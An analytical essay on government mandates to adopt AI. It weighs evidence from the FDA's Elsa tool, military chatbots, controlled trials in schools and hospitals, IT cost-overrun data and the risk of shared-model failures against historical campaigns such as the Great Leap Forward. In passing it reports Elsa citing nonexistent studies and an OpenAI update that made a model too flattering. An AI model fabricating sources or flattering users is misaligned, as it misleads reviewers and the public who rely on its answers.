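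In July CNN reported on interviews with current and former officials at the agency. Some found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries. Others said it cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones. It also couldn't open many of the documents reviewers use, including companies' submissions. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other models, could make things up, and said an update would let staff load their own documents.

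Checking Elsa's citations takes up much of the time it saves. If one citation in 20 is false, a list of 20 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one false entry ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), so a careful reviewer has to look up all of them. At five minutes each, checking a list that Elsa wrote in one minute takes more than an hour and a half. That may still be faster than starting from nothing, but a reviewer with a deadline may skip the check.

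The model caused the fabrications, but the missing documents were an integration problem that a later launch could have avoided. By December 2025, the agency reported that more than 70% of its staff had chosen to use Elsa. Voluntary use is better evidence of usefulness than installation, because people tend to drop tools that waste their time, but it doesn't show that drug reviews got faster or stayed as accurate. Models in late 2026 are also much stronger than the one CNN reported on, so the error rate those reviewers saw in 2025 is a poor guide to what they see now.

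### Chatbots for three million people

The US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial chatbots, on 9 December 2025. The site started with Google's Gemini, and the department added other suppliers' models over the following months. Some staff who saw the invitation on their work computers wondered online whether it was a trick by hackers, which suggests that the announcement reached them before any training did. By February 2026 the department reported about 1.1 million users, more than a third of its staff.

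Uptake was fast for any organisation. But a "unique user" may have logged in only once, and the department has mostly published user counts, with little about errors, time saved or tasks abandoned. This evidence suggests the mandate achieved the access it asked for, but doesn't show whether the answers were good enough for planning or intelligence work, as opposed to drafting emails.

In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks to patients from generative AI. Clinicians could already enter patients' details into two chat tools, and the officials promoting AI had not coordinated with the service's patient safety centre. The inspector general did not report that anyone had been hurt, but without such a system the department would struggle to know.

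### Where trials have found benefits

Controlled trials in public services have found gains from AI, including from ordinary chatbots. In a 2024 trial for England's Education Endowment Foundation, researchers randomly divided 259 science teachers in 68 schools into a group that planned lessons using ChatGPT and a written guide, and a group that planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the other group's 82. Experts who compared lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used AI found no difference in quality. That comparison would have shown if teachers had saved time by writing worse lessons, which a penetration rate cannot show.

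British civil servants' results were more mixed. About 20,000 of them tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade watched people do tasks in its own evaluation and found that Copilot helped with emails and summaries, but that users analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. It found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues who lacked the tool and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The self-reported figure was therefore probably somewhat high, and the benefit varied greatly by task. A mandate for every office to use the same assistant for everything will include tasks that it makes worse.

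Pupils have gained from AI as well. In 2024 the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme at public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in which teachers guided pupils through English exercises with a chatbot. Pupils who won places by lottery scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who did not, a large effect for such a short course. They also got extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the teaching. South Korea spent far more on its textbooks but did not run a comparable trial first.

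The strongest medical evidence comes from Sweden, where a trial of AI in public breast screening involved more than 105,000 women. In one group, software rated how suspicious each scan looked and sent most scans to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The most important result, reported in January 2026, was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to prove that AI was better, but the result makes a hidden loss of quality unlikely.

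An AI tool can help doctors too, if someone teaches them to use it. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. OpenAI has an interest in that result. Clinicians at first left more than a third of the most serious warnings unresolved. After Penda's managers coached them and tracked their responses, the share fell to about a fifth, although the model was the same.

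Trials like these slightly overstate how well the technology works, because the places that volunteer for them are often better run than average, as Shaoda Wang and David Yang found for Chinese policy experiments. Some also take years. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first patients in 2021 and waited two years after each woman's screening to count the cancers it had missed. But the English teachers' trial lasted ten weeks, and South Korea had almost two years between announcing its textbooks and putting them in classrooms, enough time for several trials of that length.

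## Does the record of steel, robots and software carry over to AI?

The campaigns that get into history books aren't typical, just as clinics that volunteer for an AI trial tend to be better run than most. Historians write about China's steel drive because it was a catastrophe and about Operation Warp Speed because it was a triumph. Auditors examined HealthCare.gov because it crashed, but they rarely investigate government websites that work. Although steel, robots, HealthCare.gov, Robodebt and home insulation went badly, while ships, vaccines and French reactors went well, that doesn't mean that five in eight such campaigns fail.

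China has run many more campaigns than the few usually discussed. Perry cites a 1969 study by John Gardner, who put the number of mass movements in the first 20 years of Communist rule at more than 100. Some of Mao's campaigns planted trees or dug irrigation channels. Another sent 12 million young people to live in the countryside between 1968 and 1975. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein thought it was inefficient but "undoubtedly" helped rural areas.

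A hypothetical set of 100 campaigns might include 10 disasters, 10 triumphs and 80 middling results. If historians wrote about nine of the disasters, five of the triumphs and four of the middling campaigns, half of the 18 campaigns they covered would be disasters, although the true rate is 10%.

The bias matters less for evidence about how campaigns go wrong. Researchers used data on 123 Chinese cities to detect under-reporting of pollution, and those cities had not been picked for being scandalous. So the case studies help identify mechanisms to look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating the odds of failure.

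### Forecasting from a class of similar projects

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members guessed they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and took eight years. He later called the team's guess the inside view and the record of similar teams the outside view.

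Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner picks a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, looks at how far each overshot its estimate, and assumes the new project will fall in the same range. The planner adjusts the forecast only if strong evidence shows that the new project is different. In 2004 Flyvbjerg used this method to calculate how much the British transport ministry should add to its cost estimates. Rail planners who would accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget had to add 57%.

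The closest comparison for a government AI system is probably the IT project. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from American federal agencies. The data were sufficient to calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them.

| Actual cost divided by estimate | All projects | Public | Private |
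|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Highest | 280.4 | 239.8 | 280.4 |

The typical project cost what its planners had expected, but a few extreme cases raised the mean. In the worst case, a minor software adjustment budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. HealthCare.gov's main contracts cost 1.8 times their estimate, which is about the mean but well above the median.

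Above twice the estimate, the overruns follow a power law, in which very large values are much commoner than on a bell curve. Among projects that at least double in cost, the share that reach $x$ times the estimate is about

$$\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}.$$

Under the formula, about 41% of the projects that reach twice their estimate go on to reach four times it, and 5% reach 20 times. Projects that exceeded ten times their estimate were even more common than the formula implies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so one faulty part can set off a chain of repairs.

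Public projects look riskier in the table, but they were also about twice as large initially, and the shape of the overrun distribution did not differ significantly between US government projects and the firms' projects. The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data and cancelled projects are missing.

Other samples from Flyvbjerg's group show a similar pattern. In *Overspend?* (2013), Budzier and Flyvbjerg examined 1,355 public-sector projects that cost $130 million on average. The typical project kept to its budget but took 24% longer than planned. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported that a sixth of the projects in another sample overran their budgets by an average of 200%.

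These figures are a reasonable starting point for an AI system that has to read a ministry's old databases. They fit a browser-based chatbot much less well, since an agency can cancel a subscription in a month. They also measure only money and time, not whether a system makes correct decisions, so an agency could build something as faulty as Robodebt and still be on budget.

Nobody has a comparable dataset for campaigns. To build one, researchers would have to list every campaign governments announced in some period, including the ones they dropped, and draw cases at random. They would then check each case at the deadline and again five or ten years later, using evidence from people outside the campaign. They would also need similar technologies that spread without a campaign for comparison, because some of those fail too. With 100 cases and a true failure rate of half, the estimate would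 be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Kristen Looney made a careful comparison on a much smaller scale, of rural campaigns in Taiwan, South Korea and China. As Teets and colleagues summarise it, campaigns tend to work when the goal is development rather than extraction, the central government can control local officials, and farmers have organisations that can push back. Taiwan did best and China worst. Thomas Gold, one of the reviewers, objected that China's size and violent history make it a poor match for the other two. Comparing an AI campaign with past campaigns raises the same difficulty, because the choice of cases determines much of the answer.

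### What is easier about AI

A supplier can correct a hosted model for every office at once, as OpenAI did after an update made its model too flattering. That advantage shrinks where offices run their own copies. A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own server, for example, gets a correction only when somebody installs it. Ding notes that large Chinese state-owned firms have hesitated to put data in the cloud for security reasons.

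AI is also improving faster than any technology in the older campaigns. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. An office that signed up for a mediocre hosted model in 2025 may now have an excellent one without doing anything, whereas the furnaces of 1958 didn't improve on their own. But the drug regulator's Elsa couldn't open the documents that reviewers needed, and a more capable model without access to them would have been little better.

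People also use AI by choice, a check that campaigns usually lack. Work on backyard furnaces, for example, was seldom voluntary. More than 600 million people in China use generative AI, about 142% more than a year earlier, according to openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*. *Boarding China’s Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of Chinese respondents and 48% of Americans said they used AI intentionally.

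Qian doubts that the Chinese figures show enthusiasm. Many families remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and people who expect to lose their jobs may learn AI whether or not they find it useful. The Soviet shock-work movement also grew quickly while the title of shock worker lost its value. Fear probably doesn't explain most of the 600 million users, though, since much of what people do with a chatbot is invisible to their employers.

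AI can help to test software, including the software used alongside it, more cheaply than any Soviet computer department could have. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest in which AI systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

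A model can also check another model's work, but only if the two make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a tool makes 1,000 errors and a checker that shares none of them catches 90%, 100 remain. If the checker would have made half of those errors itself, it catches only 90% of the other 500, or 450, and 550 remain.

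### What is harder about AI

A language model's errors are harder to notice than brittle iron snapping or a cracked biogas tank leaking, because a wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. Robodebt's wrong letters also read as well as its correct ones, but the scheme applied one written rule to everybody, and a lawyer could find the fault by reading that rule. Nobody can read a language model's rules that way, so people can find its faults only by checking its answers.

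People are not very good at catching a model's mistakes. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, including one designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved that task, against 60 to 70% of those who used it. The result shows that trained professionals can accept a wrong answer they would have avoided on their own. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up.

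Updates can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with ability. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether various numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly "not prime", so neither had really been checking whether the numbers were prime. Models are far better at arithmetic now, but an office that has built its procedures around a model's behaviour can still have problems when that behaviour changes, even if the new model is more capable.

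Good results in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models, given the same descriptions directly, named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Some had left out important details, and others misunderstood the replies. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a ministry facing a deadline is most likely to test a model without users.

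### One model in a thousand offices

Chinese experts often complain that cities duplicate one another's AI projects. Fu quotes Robin Li of Baidu, who called the repeated development of basic models a tremendous waste and wanted developers to build on a small number of them. Sharing models could save money, but if many offices use the same one, a single flaw can cause errors in all of them.

If any AI system has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, 1,000 offices running separate systems will have about 10 failures in an average year. If all the offices run one model, the average is still 10, but about 99 years in 100 will have no failures and the other will have 1,000. The table adds a middle case, in which five independent models serve 200 offices each.

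| In a given year | 1,000 separate systems | Five models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed offices | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no office fails | 0.004% | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that 200 or more fail | practically zero | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | one in 10 billion | 1% |

Splitting the offices among five models makes a large failure about five times as likely, but makes it almost impossible for every office to fail at once. Whether this is better than using one model depends on how much spare capacity the government has. If retired staff and neighbouring offices can cover for 30 failed offices, that will almost always be enough with five models, because more than 20 offices would fail at once only about once in 650 years.

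Real systems fall between these cases. Let $n$ be the number of offices, $p$ each one's chance of failure and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures, which runs from 0 for unconnected systems to 1 for a single shared one. The average number of failures is $np$ in every case, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a year strays from the average, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

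The standard deviation is 3.1 offices with no correlation, 10.4 with a correlation of only 0.01, and 99.5 with complete correlation. A small common element, such as the same cloud provider or training data, therefore matters a great deal when there are many offices. Kim and colleagues found shared errors that suggest even models from rival companies are not fully independent.

Sharing has advantages that this arithmetic leaves out. If an office takes 30 days to repair its own system, while a supplier repairs a shared model in one day, offices lose 300 office-days in an average year with separate systems and 10 with the shared model. Sharing can also help offices find quiet faults sooner. If each office has a 1% chance every month of noticing a fault, an office on its own takes more than eight years on average to notice it, but someone among 1,000 offices will almost certainly notice in the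 first month. That helps only if the person who notices can report it and somebody warns the other 999 offices.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost their systems at the same time, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand. A bug in the company's checking program had let the bad file through, and CrowdStrike sent it to every customer at once. If it had sent the file to a few thousand machines first, most of the damage would not have happened.

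An AI service can have a shared fault without crashing. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the way Anthropic ran its Claude models made some answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, these users couldn't be sure that anything had broken.

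### Is it another Great Leap Forward?

Several writers have compared AI drives with Mao's campaigns. A commentary in Fortune (2023) compared his promise to overtake British steel with the arrival of generative AI. The fullest comparison is The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era*. In the late 1950s, Chinese villagers called reporting an impossible harvest "launching a satellite", and the article's author sees the same habit in official talk about AI. The author cites an official count of 4,311 leading AI companies and bets that most of them don't develop AI. That suspicion is reasonable, but an inflated company count does much less harm than an inflated harvest report, which leads officials to take grain that doesn't exist.

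The science writer Fang Shimin attacks a different claim in *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (2026). A dean at Peking University had predicted that China would beat the United States in AI within three to five years, partly thanks to central leadership and the "whole-nation system". Fang notes that this term comes from sport, where the system won medals in events that few other countries cared about but did nothing for Chinese football, and he argues that AI is more like football. But his argument is about inventing the best models, and a hospital can benefit from a good model that isn't the best in the world.

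Han, Not Solo's *The AI Great Leap Forward* (2026) applies the comparison outside China, likening company bosses' orders that everyone adopt AI to the backyard furnaces. An executive who counts how many employees use a tool has the same measurement problem as a ministry, but a company that misleads itself eventually has to answer to its customers.

On the other side, *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) emphasises the break after Mao's death. Mao put ideology above science and persecuted scientists, while Deng Xiaoping relied on science and technology to drive the whole economy. China then built 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in under 16 years. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a structure that China lacked in 1958, in which the state provides power, computing centres and trained people, and companies compete using these resources. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster,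 praises the many small companies that try different things in parallel. CGTN has an obvious interest in saying so, but competition among suppliers does reduce the risk that everyone adopts the same bad idea.

Internet Plus is a more recent precedent. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) credits it with real results but, like Sheehan, thinks AI will be harder to spread than the apps of that time.

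China's AI sceptics can speak more freely today than sceptics could in 1958, when the party had just demoted engineers for their warnings. Fu describes professors who call the field overhyped, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has publicly warned of existential risks. Fang, however, writes that a debate about the dangers of AI couldn't happen in China. A county official who reports that the county's own system doesn't work may also be less safe than a famous professor.

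The government may also react too late to faults that are hard to see. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* describes Chinese "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new technology run and step in when harm becomes visible. That approach suited the early internet, and it would probably catch an AI system that crashed. It would work much less well for a system that gets 1% of benefit payments slightly wrong, because nothing visible would prompt officials to step in.

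The comparison with the Great Leap fails on scale, because an AI mandate doesn't pull 100 million people out of the fields at harvest time and an office chatbot couldn't plausibly cause a famine. It also fails on the state of the technology, because AI is much more useful than a village furnace was. The comparison holds only for the mechanisms, some of which depend on officials' incentives and some on the equipment.

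| Mechanism | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to whatever the target counts | Yes | It depends on what officials gain, not on the machine |
| A loose definition meets the goal | Yes, more easily | "Using AI" is vaguer than a tonne of steel or a robot |
| Bad news doesn't reach the top | Yes | The reporting lines are the same, and plausible errors produce fewer complaints |
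| Many sites fail together | Yes, more than before | Thousands of offices may depend on a few suppliers |
| A last-minute rush spoils the work | Partly | Access takes minutes, but connecting records and training staff still takes months |
| Nobody pays for upkeep | Partly | A supplier repairs hosted models, but each office has to check its own use |
| Overcapacity | For computing centres, not for software | Another user of a program costs little, while an idle chip loses value |
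| People destroy useful things to make useless ones | Rarely | Most offices can go back to the old method |

Villagers who melted their woks and shovels in 1958 couldn't get them back, whereas an office that adopts an AI tool still has its old forms and files and can return to them if the tool works badly. An important exception to the last row is an office that has dismissed the clerks who knew how to read those files. It has lost both the old method and the people who could have noticed that the new one was wrong.
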